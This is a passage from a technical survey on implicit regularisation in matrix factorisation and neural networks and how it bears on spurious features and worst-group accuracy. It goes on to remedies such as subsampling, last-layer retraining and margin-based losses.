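multiplied by how strongly the loss pulls in that direction. With N = 1 the size of σ makes no difference. With two factors and an equal pull, a singular value of 0.01 grows at 1/100 of the speed of one of size 1, and with three factors at about 1/460. A few singular values therefore grow large and fit the data before the others have grown noticeably.

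The scale of the initialisation also matters here. In Woodworth and colleagues' matrix-completion experiments, training from a small initialisation nearly minimised the nuclear norm, while the kernel regime corresponded to the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm. They argue that "small" must be judged relative to the width of the factors (the number of hidden units between them), because a very wide factorisation can stay in the kernel regime even when the product of its factors starts close to zero.

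### A case where every norm grows without limit

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) constructs a matrix-completion problem in which a small norm is incompatible with a low effective rank. The matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), with x missing. Minimising any norm keeps x bounded, and the common norms are smallest at x = 0. Every exact fit has rank 2, but the effective rank falls towards 1 as x grows, reaching about 1.001 at x = 100.

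Training lowers the rank at the expense of the norm when the product of the factors starts with a positive determinant:

1. A singular value grows ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it can't pass through zero. The determinant therefore stays positive throughout training.
2. If e is the current value of the bottom-right entry, a positive determinant means that x·e is larger than the product of the two off-diagonal entries.
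3. As the model fits the data, that product approaches 1 and e approaches 0. The size of x must then grow without limit.

Under common random initialisations, the determinant is positive with probability ½, however small the initial weights. Razin and Cohen show that when it is positive, every norm is at least a constant divided by the square root of the loss, minus another constant. They separately prove that the loss reaches zero for two factors whose product starts at a small multiple of the identity matrix.

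The same argument applies to the matrix with known entries 1, 2 and 2, whose determinant is x − 4. If the determinant starts positive, it can't end negative, so x can't end below 4. This rules out both x = 0, which minimises the Frobenius norm, and x = 1, which minimises the nuclear norm. If the determinant starts negative, the theorem doesn't limit x in this way.

The original conjecture concerns symmetric factorisations, W = UUᵀ, and this example doesn't refute it. A 2×2 matrix of this form never has a negative determinant, so x is always at least 4, and the nuclear norm and the rank are both smallest at x = 4. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a 4×4 example in which different symmetric factorisations minimise the nuclear norm and the rank. Each of the six observed entries is 1 or 100. The smallest possible nuclear norm is 400,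 at rank 2, but training with very small steps from a vanishingly small start converges to a rank-1 matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002.

Low rank is therefore a better general description than any norm, but it has exceptions too. Suppose the only observed entries of a 2×2 matrix are 1 and 2 on the diagonal. If both factors start as multiples of the identity matrix, every update is diagonal, so training ends at a matrix with zeros off the diagonal. This matrix has the smallest possible nuclear norm, 3, but its rank is 2, even though setting both missing entries to √2 would have given rank 1.

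*Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) finds this pattern more generally. As more observations connect the entries through shared rows and columns, the bias shifts from low nuclear norm to low rank. So the two sides of the dispute were partly describing different data.

### When the low-rank bias holds

*Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (Hou, Sra and Yurtsever, 2025) tested how well the bias holds outside idealised limits by trying to recover 100×100 matrices of rank 3 from 900 entries. After a million steps, standard factorisation gave only approximately low-rank solutions. The smaller singular values fell off faster when training started closer to zero, while the step size had no clear effect. A modified version, which limits the size of the factors and adds a trainable diagonal matrix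 between them, reached a true rank of 3 from every starting scale tested.

When the data determine the whole matrix, the model can be low rank only temporarily. Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, study this case for a fully observed symmetric target. With two factors that start at δ times the identity matrix, learning an eigenvalue λ of the target takes a time roughly proportional to ln(λ/δ²)/λ. For δ = 0.01, an eigenvalue of 10 takes about an eighth as long to learn as an eigenvalue of 1, and between those two times the model is close to rank 1. Wang and Chou give conditions on the gaps between eigenvalues, the starting scale and the step size that guarantee a low-rank phase, and prove that it still occurs when the target contains small errors.

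Rigorous results are still mostly confined to simple settings like these, as Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. They propose measuring the bias of a real network by finding which penalty would balance the loss gradient left at the end of training. The method recovers known ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties. But an interpolating model trained with squared loss has no remaining gradient, so this method can't detect the preferences described here. Their alternative looks for differences between the weight updates and the loss gradient during training, but plain gradient descent on the full training set produces none.

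### Spurious features in factorised models

A missing matrix entry corresponds to an unseen direction in Khani and Liang's noiseless regression. The training data contain no information about either, so the implicit bias alone determines the value the model assigns. Filling in 4 is right if the rows of the true matrix are proportional and wrong if the true entry is 0. Khani and Liang's result concerns the Euclidean norm, and Gunasekar and colleagues' work supports using that norm for models trained directly on their weights, but not for factorised ones.

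A low-rank bias could itself create reliance on a spurious feature, as a constructed example shows. Suppose the rows of the matrix are two outputs of one network, and the columns are a spurious feature and a core feature. The second output has a weight of 2 on the spurious feature and 1 on the core feature. The first output has a weight of 2 on the core feature, but its weight on the spurious feature is missing because that feature was always zero in its training examples. The minimum Euclidean norm solution sets the missing weight to 0. The rank-1 solution sets it to 4, because both outputs must then have the same ratio of spurious to core weight.

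None of the matrix-completion experiments above measures reliance on a spurious feature, so the link between low rank and spurious features remains an analogy. There is direct evidence on the separate question of whether a factorised model learns a spurious signal in the data. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, Gu and Fang, 2024) studies training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Each label is the sum of a core part, which is the same in every environment, and a spurious part, whose strength varies between environments but doesn't average to zero.

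Stochastic gradient descent provably learns both the core part and the average spurious part if every batch mixes the environments. If each batch comes from a single environment and the steps are large, it learns the core part and almost none of the spurious part.

The difference arises because factorised weights grow by a percentage at each step. Suppose the core part always has strength 1, the spurious part has strength 7 in one environment and −5 in the other, and the step size is 0.1. Early in training, each step multiplies the core part of the factors by 1.1. When each batch mixes the two environments, the spurious part's strength averages 1, so it grows just as fast. When batches alternate between environments, its multiplier alternates between 1.7 and 0.5, so it shrinks by 15% every two steps, even though the average multiplier is 1.1.

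In Xu and colleagues' simulations with 100×100 matrices, the spurious part disappeared only when its strength varied enough between environments and the step size was large enough. The proof also requires the core and spurious parts to be nearly perpendicular and the starting weights to be small. The result covers one kind of neural network, a two-layer network with squared activations, because it is mathematically a factorised matrix model.

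More data of the same kind would not remove this spurious part, because it belongs to the best predictor for the pooled data. Here, whether the model learns it depends on how the batches divide the data and on the step size. A preference for low norm or low rank does not explain its removal, since a model trained on mixed batches starts from an equally small initialisation and still learns it.

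## Whether neural networks behave as the linear theory predicts

Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, which the factorised models above leave out. Their output is therefore not linear in the input, but it can still be almost linear in the weights, in which case the minimum-norm results carry over almost unchanged. For other nonlinear networks, these results are at best a guide.

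### Networks that stay close to their starting weights

Let w₀ be a network's random starting weights. If training moves them only slightly, the output on an input x is close to

f(x, w₀) + g(x)·(w − w₀),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at the start. This is a linear model with one feature for every weight in the network. The inner products g(x)·g(x′) between examples make up the *neural tangent kernel*, and training amounts to regression with that kernel.

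Very wide networks can stay close to their starting weights because the change in output is spread across many units. If the output is a sum of k hidden units, each unit needs to change by only about 1/k to change the output by 1 on one example.

With squared error, gradient descent on this linear model ends at the exact fit closest to w₀. "Minimum norm" therefore refers to the distance between the final weights and w₀, not the size of the weights. The earlier results on minimum-norm regression apply with g(x) in place of the raw input, so the model can use a background with little weight change if the background accounts for much of the variance in the gradient features. In classification the weights keep growing, so the linear approximation eventually fails.

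In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2023) use this setting to study a spurious feature that is uncorrelated with the label, such as a border of random noise around a photograph. They apply the same test as in their later work on regression, replacing the core part of a training example x₁ with that of another image. If the output still tends to match x₁'s label, y₁, the model has memorised the border.

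Let f₋₁ be the model that results from leaving this example out of training. Putting the example back moves the weights only along the part of its features that is perpendicular to those of all other training examples, since the others already fit. The output on any input x therefore changes by

f(x) − f₋₁(x) = A(x)·(y₁ − f₋₁(x₁)).

The bracketed term is the error the model would make on the training example if that example were left out of training. A(x) measures how much of the training example's perpendicular part x shares, and it equals 1 when x is the training example. Bombari and Mondelli prove that A(x) is close to a positive constant when x shares only the border with the training example, for both random features and the tangent kernel of a two-layer network.

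For the tangent kernel, the constant A has an exact formula. It depends on the network's nonlinear function and on r, the share of the input that the border takes up. If the function's derivative is a constant plus a linear term, A is r², which is 0.25 when r is one half. If a seventh-order Hermite polynomial replaces the linear term, A is r⁸, or about 0.004 for the same r. Experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 agreed with the direction of this prediction.

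The covariance between the output and y₁ is at most A·√(R·Var(y)), where R is the mean squared test error. With A = 0.25, labels of variance 1 and R = 0.04, the covariance can't exceed 0.05. Memorisation of borders therefore fades as the model generalises better. The same pattern appeared in ordinary fully connected, convolutional and ResNet networks, which do change their features. As the training set grew, test accuracy rose and accuracy from the border alone fell.

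The theorems cover interpolating models, but memorising a random border does not harm predictions on a new image with a new border. The theorems matter here because they extend a result from the random-features model to the tangent kernel, namely that nonlinear combinations of the input give a model the capacity to memorise.

### A linear spurious feature and an XOR core feature

Networks in practice usually change their features during training, and much less is proved about them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses one case from start to finish. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, written −x1·x2, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Knowing only x1 or only x2 doesn't help predict the label. The spurious feature, x3, equals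 the label except in a fraction p of examples, where p < 1/2.

The network has two layers and uses the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers together on the logistic loss, starting from small random weights and using fresh examples at every step. The theorem requires p to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. Under that condition, after about (log d)/η steps, where η is the step size, accuracy is close to 100% on the majority and close to zero on the minority. Without x3, the network would learn XOR in about as many steps.

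The proof follows the weights through three stages:

1. In a very short opening stage, each hidden unit's weight on x3 takes the same sign as the unit's output weight.
2. The weights on x3 then grow by a roughly constant percentage per step. The weights on the XOR pattern can grow at a similar rate, but the push that starts them off is smaller by a factor of about √d.
3. Once x3 gives the majority examples a large margin m, their gradients shrink like e^(−m). The XOR feature depends on those gradients and almost stops growing.

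The outcome can change later in training if p stays fixed. The minority examples, which the network gets wrong, push back against x3, and its contribution levels off at a margin of ln((1 − p)/p). LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate what follows for a single idealised hidden unit. The XOR feature grows at a rate of

2p(1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/p)

and eventually overtakes the spurious one. For an XOR weight that starts at 0.001, their formula gives these times:

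| Minority share p | Margin from x3 when it levels off | Steps until XOR overtakes, times η |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 571 |

The paper gives no full proof for fixed p. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough minority, several hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the spurious feature. The network eventually classified both groups correctly.

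### Strength, complexity and speed

A second result from 2026, mentioned earlier, allows the core feature to be learnable from the start. In the exact form given in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, the spurious part of the output grows faster early in training if

spurious strength × (2 × majority share − 1) > core strength.

In Waterbirds, where the majority share is 95%, the factor in brackets is 0.9, so the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird. If the share were 75%, the background would have to be twice as strong. When the condition holds, the average margin is at first positive for majority examples and negative for minority ones. The proof uses the tangent kernel and covers only an initial period of training.

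The same factor appears in the XOR proof, where the initial gradient on x3 is proportional to ½ − p. The XOR feature has almost no gradient at that point, so even a weak correlation is enough for the network to start learning x3 first. In a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds, outputs computed from the background alone also converged much earlier than outputs computed from the bird alone.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found most of this behaviour experimentally in *Complexity Matters*, before it was proved. They measured a feature's complexity by how long gradient training takes to learn it. Many of their tests used parities, which are products of several ±1 inputs (XOR is the parity of two, up to sign). In a typical run, the core feature was a product of ten inputs and the spurious feature was a product of four. The network had two layers and 100 hidden units, and it too was trained on fresh examples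 at every step.

The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with it. Once a network has made the best use of the spurious feature, the gradient towards the core feature falls to 4p(1 − p) of its normal size, where p is the fraction of examples on which the two features disagree. This is 36% when they disagree on 10% of examples and 4% when they disagree on 1%. The networks still eventually learned the core feature perfectly when the two features agreed on 99% of examples. Separate groups of hidden units handled the two features, as in the later XOR simulations.

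Networks sometimes learn core and spurious features at the same time, rather than the spurious ones first. This happened when Qiu and colleagues used "staircase" functions for both features. These functions combine x1, x1·x2, x1·x2·x3 and so on, so that learning the short products helps with the long ones.

### Order of learning and the final solution

These results on speed concern which feature a network learns first, and that feature may or may not dominate at the end of training. None of them is a minimum-norm effect. Training uses fresh examples at every step, so there is no fixed training set to interpolate and no choice among exact fits.

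A network can keep relying on a spurious feature even if training does not favour small weights. Suppose the core feature adds b to every example's margin, while the spurious feature adds γ to majority margins and subtracts γ from minority margins. With a 10% minority, the γ that minimises the logistic loss is 2.2 when b is zero and falls towards 1.1 as b grows. Minimising the loss therefore does not remove the spurious feature completely, though its share of the output shrinks towards zero. Nagarajan and colleagues' four-point example behaves in the same way. Qiu and colleagues write that γ itself goes to zero, but it does so only relative to b.

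Longer training on a fixed dataset should help to tell the two effects apart. If reliance on the spurious feature comes from the order of learning, it should fade as the network learns the core feature, but if it comes from the final solution, it should remain or grow.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of the second kind in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They fine-tuned the image network ConvNeXt-V2 on CelebA and the language model BERT on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group. To balance the classes, they gave the rarer class more weight or sampled it more often. Worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on and ended up no better than without the balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the few minority examples that the method repeats most. That fits the account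 in which a network memorises the exceptions and loss weights stop having an effect, but they did not measure the norm of the solutions.

### Whether larger models do worse on minorities

The linear theory's best-known prediction for neural networks is that a network with more capacity to memorise performs worse on its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues found this in 2020 using a loss that gave extra weight to small groups. The choice of loss matters because most later studies that disagree used other objectives.

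In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of ResNet, VGG, MobileNet and BERT models on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI. They trained with the ordinary, unweighted loss until training accuracy was at or close to 100%. Larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. Among pretrained models, a ResNet152 had about 18% less worst-group error on Waterbirds than a ResNet18, and larger BERT models did better on MultiNLI. Size made little difference on CelebA or for models trained from scratch.

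This contradicts the 2020 experiments less directly than it seems to, because small models beat large ones in those experiments only with the reweighted loss. When Pham and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds setup without reweighting, the error fell at first, then stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 random features. The new finding is that pretrained models can improve with size.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues tested this with pretrained models, using six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and five of BERT that ranged from 3.4 million to 101 million weights. They balanced the classes but not the groups, didn't stop training early, and marked the interpolation point, the size at which each architecture reached 100% training accuracy. With a suitable balancing method, increasing model size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points among models that interpolated and up to 40 points among those that didn't.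 On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept rising well beyond the interpolation point. On CivilComments, it fell slightly after that point. BERT never interpolated MultiNLI.

Whether larger models did better depended largely on class balancing. Without it, or with an unsuitable balancing method, they did no better than smaller models or did worse, most severely on CivilComments. When the team repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes, the benefit of size on Waterbirds grew. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every model size but did not change how accuracy varied with size.

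I don't think these results refute the memorisation account, because a larger pretrained model differs from a smaller one in more than its capacity to memorise. It may also recognise birds better, which corresponds to less noise in the core feature of the linear model. In the worked example based on Sagawa and colleagues' model, reducing the variance of the core noise from 1 to 0.25 changes the minimum-norm weights to about 1.17 on the core feature and 0.55 on the spurious one, and lowers the minority error from 82% to about 15%. Better features can therefore outweigh extra memorisation. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its near-linear model of fine-tuning, where the stronger model needs fewer features for the task and partly separates the core ones from the spurious ones.

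The results show that a larger interpolating network is not always worse for minority groups. That prediction holds only if the quality of the features stays fixed as the model grows.

### The learned features or the final layer

A network's final layer is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. If those features are good and the final layer causes the failure, the linear theory could explain the failure even in a network that learns its features.

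Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, tested this on CelebA and Waterbirds. They first trained overparameterised networks with the ordinary loss, which gave poor accuracy on the rare groups. They then tried two corrections that leave the learned features unchanged. One retrains only the final layer, for instance on data with fewer examples from the majority groups. The other keeps the whole network and moves the decision threshold by an amount that depends on the spurious feature.

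Both corrections were competitive with methods that change training, so the networks must have learned usable core features. After correction, larger models could have lower worst-group error than smaller ones. Menon and colleagues also found that the outputs for rare groups had shifted in a consistent direction, which is why adjusting the decision threshold can help.

The linear model predicts a shift of this kind. In the worked example, the spurious feature adds 0.80 to every majority margin and subtracts 0.80 from every minority margin. With a threshold that cancels the shift, predictions would depend only on the noisy core feature, so the minority error would fall from 82% to 16% and the majority error would rise from 0.2% to 16%. The agreement between the model and the networks supports a linear account of the final layer. It doesn't show that minimizing the norm caused the shift, since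 the outputs would shift in the same way if the network had learned the spurious feature first.

### Large pretrained models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 194 public models that match images with text and have between 63 million and 3.6 billion weights. Without training on the tasks, each model chose the description that best matched the image, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". The study used ImageNet to test general accuracy, CelebA to test the effect of one spurious feature, and UrbanCars, the dataset of urban and country cars by Li and colleagues, to test the effect of two at once.

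The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The last two columns come from 26 comparisons in which only model size changed.

| Test | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data | Average change with a larger model | Better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 points | 25 / 1 |
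| CelebA, worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 points | 10 / 16 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 points | 12 / 13 |

The UrbanCars average is weak evidence that increasing model size does harm, because the results vary so much. In one family, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as the models grew. The results for groups within UrbanCars are more informative. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when background and object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when neither did. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was about the same in both cases (0.53 and 0.54).

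Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful selection of training data with a gain of up to 25 percentage points. Models trained on one filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. But the two averages cover different kinds of model, and models trained on another curated dataset averaged only 49.7%, so selection alone may not explain the gap.

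These models never fitted the labels of the test tasks, so the study can't confirm or refute a theory about interpolation. It does show that greater model size doesn't reliably remove reliance on spurious features.

Results for language models are similar. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares the 8, 70 and 405 billion-weight versions of Tülu 3, an open model, after fine-tuning on the same data. All three learned accidental patterns from the data. For instance, they gave shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, and left out the usual introductory sentence when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". The smallest model followed such patterns most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

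The content of the fine-tuning data had a clearer effect in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, one with 11 billion weights and one with 7 billion. As the share of examples with misleading cues rose, both models got better at handling kinds of misleading cue they had not seen in training, but got worse on ordinary questions, where the usual cues help.

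## Which remedies change the solution an interpolating model reaches

A max-margin classifier depends on which examples it must fit, what margin it must give each of them, and which norm it minimises. Reweighting the loss changes none of these, so it doesn't change the solution an interpolating linear model reaches. Deleting or whitening features changes what the norm measures, as earlier sections described. The remedies below change the examples or the margins, or keep the model from interpolating.

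### Discarding majority examples

Subsampling discards random examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. This lowers the norm needed to fit the training data using a noisy core feature, because fewer majority examples need memorising, but it doesn't lower the norm needed when using the spurious feature.

In the worked example based on Sagawa and colleagues' model, there are 950 majority and 50 minority examples, and subsampling keeps 50 of each. The spurious feature then matches the label only half the time, so its best weight is zero. The minority error falls from 82% to 16%, while the majority error rises from 0.2% to 16%.

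On CelebA, subsampling keeps only 3.4% of the training images. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the images with a reweighted loss. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group errors.

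The discarded examples also contain information about the core feature, and losing it can increase the overall error. On the data based on Puli and colleagues' task, with 900 majority examples, 100 minority examples and 2,000 noise features, the max-margin classifier misclassifies 91% of new minority examples and about 10% of new examples overall. Keeping only 100 majority examples removes the weight on the spurious feature, but the same approximation as before gives a core weight of 0.1 and noise weights with a norm of 0.3. The classifier then misclassifies about 37% of new examples in every group. Puli and colleagues also warn that models overfit more easily on the smaller dataset. Subsampling works best when the core feature is easy to learn from few examples, as it often is for a pretrained network.

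### Why the extremes of each group matter

Discarding data can also help for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain the improvement through the most extreme examples in each group. A max-margin classifier depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary, and the most extreme examples in a larger group usually lie further from the group's average. For instance, the largest of 3,498 standard normal numbers is typically about 3.6, while the largest of 56 is about 2.3.

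Chaudhuri and colleagues model four groups that have the same round shape but different centres. The label moves the centre along one direction, and the spurious feature moves it by a distance ψ along another. If the majority groups extend far enough beyond the minority groups, the minority examples no longer touch the margin, so the classifier is the same as it would be without them and uses the spurious feature. They prove that this happens in large samples when the larger majority groups extend over about 2ψ farther from their centres than the minority groups do, and that subsampling then lowers the worst-group error.

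The outcome differs for distributions with a hard edge. If the numbers are uniform between −1 and 1, the largest of 56 is already about 0.96, so extra examples barely extend the group's range. As the groups grow, the max-margin classifier converges to the one that uses only the core feature, and subsampling has no advantage.

This is the mechanism behind the hard and easy images in Nagarajan and colleagues' geometric skew, with conditions on the data under which it occurs. Those conditions are narrow. For groups of 3,498 and 56 examples, the extremes differ by about 1.3, so the theorem covers only spurious features that move a group's centre by less than about 0.65 standard deviations. The background in Waterbirds may well have a stronger effect.

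Chaudhuri and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to the final features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50. Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were nearly as large when the classifier used only the four principal directions with the most variance (66% to 89% and 40% to 83%). A linear classifier can't memorise hundreds of exceptions with four features, so memorisation in the final layer can't explain these gains. But a classifier that can't fit its training data also favours the majority simply because the majority has more examples. The histograms of the top features have tails, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that the tails caused the low worst-group accuracy.

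### Retraining the last layer

Instead of discarding data before training, one can train the whole network on everything and balance only the data for its final layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call this Deep Feature Reweighting. It has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed.
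3. Fit a new last layer, by logistic regression, to a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size.

The held-out set is small compared with the number of features, so the new layer could still memorise it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore add an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes the weights on most features to zero, and average the weights learned on ten random balanced subsets.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, new last layer |
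|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The method can work only if the network has already learned the core feature. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on images of the same kinds of bird against a plain grey background. The network could recognise the birds well, but the background had more influence on its output.

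A new last layer can't fully correct a network whose earlier layers haven't learned the core feature well enough. In one test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck, and the vehicle was the core feature. A new last layer could not identify the vehicle accurately when the digit had matched the label in every training image, but it did almost as well as a network trained without the digits when they had matched in 99% of images. Another test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard ResNet-50 followed an object's shape rather than its texture in 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

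Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded, more cautiously, that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

Retraining the last layer can help even when the held-out set is an unbalanced part of the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that this is mainly because the held-out set has better group balance. The researchers had first suspected that held-out examples help gradient descent reach a better solution by undoing neural collapse, the tendency of a network's final features to shrink towards a single point per class late in training. They also found that two methods that don't use group labels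 to fit the new layer, one of them Automatic Feature Reweighting, work by balancing the groups implicitly. So last-layer retraining appears to work for much the same reason as subsampling, but it lets the earlier layers learn from all the data.

### Larger margins for smaller groups

A training loss can change an interpolating solution without discarding anything if it changes the required margins. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, study the loss

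ω·log(1 + e^ι·e^(−Δ·margin)),

where ω, ι and Δ can differ between groups. For large margins this is close to

e^(−(Δ·margin − ι − ln ω)).

The effect of the shift ι therefore fades as the margins grow, just as that of the loss weight ω does. The factor Δ multiplies the margin, so its effect never fades. Kini and colleagues prove that on separable data, as the limit on the norm of the weights rises, the direction that minimises this loss tends to the solution of

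minimise ‖w‖² subject to margin ≥ 1/Δ for every training example.

A group with Δ = 0.5 therefore has to have twice the usual margin.

Requiring a larger margin on minority images corrects the earlier example with hard and easy animal images. There, the max-margin weights were 1.6 on the core feature and 0.6 on the spurious one, which gave new hard minority images a margin of −0.2. If minority images must have a margin of 2, the weights become 2.4 and 0.4, and the margin on hard minority images rises to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The model then classifies them correctly, even though none were in the training set. At a required margin of 4, the spurious weight is zero.

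Noisy core features make the correction more expensive. In the worked count with 50 minority examples out of 1,000, the cost formula gives:

| Required minority margin | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Error on new minority examples | Error on new majority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 82% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 40% | 4% |
| 10.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 16% | 16% |

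The model in the last row has the same errors as subsampling but fits all 1,000 examples. However, it reaches most of the larger minority margin by memorising, which is harmless only while the noise lists are nearly perpendicular to each other. If the required minority margin were above 10.5, the spurious weight would become negative and the majority would become the worst group.

On Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues set Δ to the group's size divided by that of the largest group, raised to the power 0.3. Waterbirds on land then need a margin about 3.5 times that of landbirds on land. After 300 passes through the data, with no early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with the ordinary loss, 70.1% with shifts alone, 75.4% with factors alone and 76.7% with both. The ranking fits the theorem, although the difference between the last two figures is within the variation between runs. They didn't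 tune the exponent, so a different value might improve accuracy further.

Early in training, when the model's outputs are still near zero, an example's influence on the update is proportional to ω·Δ, so a small factor Δ reduces the minority's influence. Kini and colleagues keep the shift ι in the loss because it offsets this reduction and speeds up training.

### Equal margins for every example

Group-dependent margins require group labels for the training set. Puli and colleagues avoid this requirement by encouraging the same margin on every example. A model that relies on the spurious feature tends to have larger margins on the majority than on the minority, so evening out the margins reduces that reliance.

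Whitening worked in their task, which has a perfect core feature and more examples than features, because a model with equal margins there uses only the core feature. In their proof, equal margins of size m impose n equations, one per example, on fewer than n weights. A weight of m on the core feature and zero elsewhere satisfies all of them. Random noise makes this solution unique, as long as the spurious feature sometimes agrees with the label and sometimes doesn't. The max-margin classifier has to satisfy inequalities instead of equations, so it can rely more on the spurious feature than on the core one.

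When there are more features than examples, many classifiers give every training example the same margin, and the one with the smallest norm is minimum-norm regression on the labels. Whitening led to the same solution, which still misclassified about 76% of new minority examples in the case with 1,000 training examples and 2,000 noise features.

Puli and colleagues propose four losses, which they call margin control. All of them fall as the margin grows, but only up to a point:

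- *σ-damp* multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. For a setting T, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28·T. (The paper gives 0.278·T, which is the damped margin at that point.)
- *σ-stitch* treats a margin above a threshold u as if it were the same distance below u.
- *marg-log* adds a penalty proportional to log(1 + output²).
- *Spectral decoupling*, an earlier method, adds a penalty proportional to output².

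They compared these with two methods that first train an ordinary model and use it to guess which examples belong to the minority. Just Train Twice then gives more weight to the examples the first model got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast trains a second model to represent examples of the same class similarly across the guessed groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy when they chose settings without group labels.

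| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 60.0% | 67.8% | 61.4% |
| Margin control, range of the four losses | 74.5–78.7% | 70.3–76.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat every alternative on every dataset, though each figure is an average of only two runs. The networks had far more weights than training examples, so the uniqueness proof doesn't apply to them.

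When the core feature is noisy, equal margins are a poor target for the same reason that whitening was.

### Stopping before the model interpolates

Reweighting can work if training stops early or a penalty keeps the weights small, because a loss weight shifts a margin by a fixed amount, which still matters while margins are small. Sagawa and colleagues found that, in large models, combining reweighting with a stronger ridge penalty lowered the worst-group error but raised the average error. As described earlier, the penalty also favours high-variance features, which may be the spurious ones.

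Ordinary training benefits from similar restraint. In Puli and colleagues' CelebA experiments, worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the penalty on the weights. The best model came from the 13th epoch, when the loss was about 0.4 on both the majority and minority groups. That loss corresponds to a margin of only 0.7, far below the margins reached late in training. Puli and colleagues interpret this as accidental margin control, but a network that had not yet memorised the exceptions in its training data would look the same.

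Memorisation-aware training, by Bayat and colleagues, targets those exceptions. It trains two networks on random halves of the data and has each predict the labels of the other half. Neither network has memorised the examples it predicts, so both tend to get minority examples wrong. A final network then trains on all the data with a loss that adds the logarithm of the held-out probabilities to its outputs. If these probabilities are 5% for a minority example's correct label and 95% for the wrong one, the loss subtracts ln 19, or about 2.9, from the example's margin, so the network has to learn more from it.

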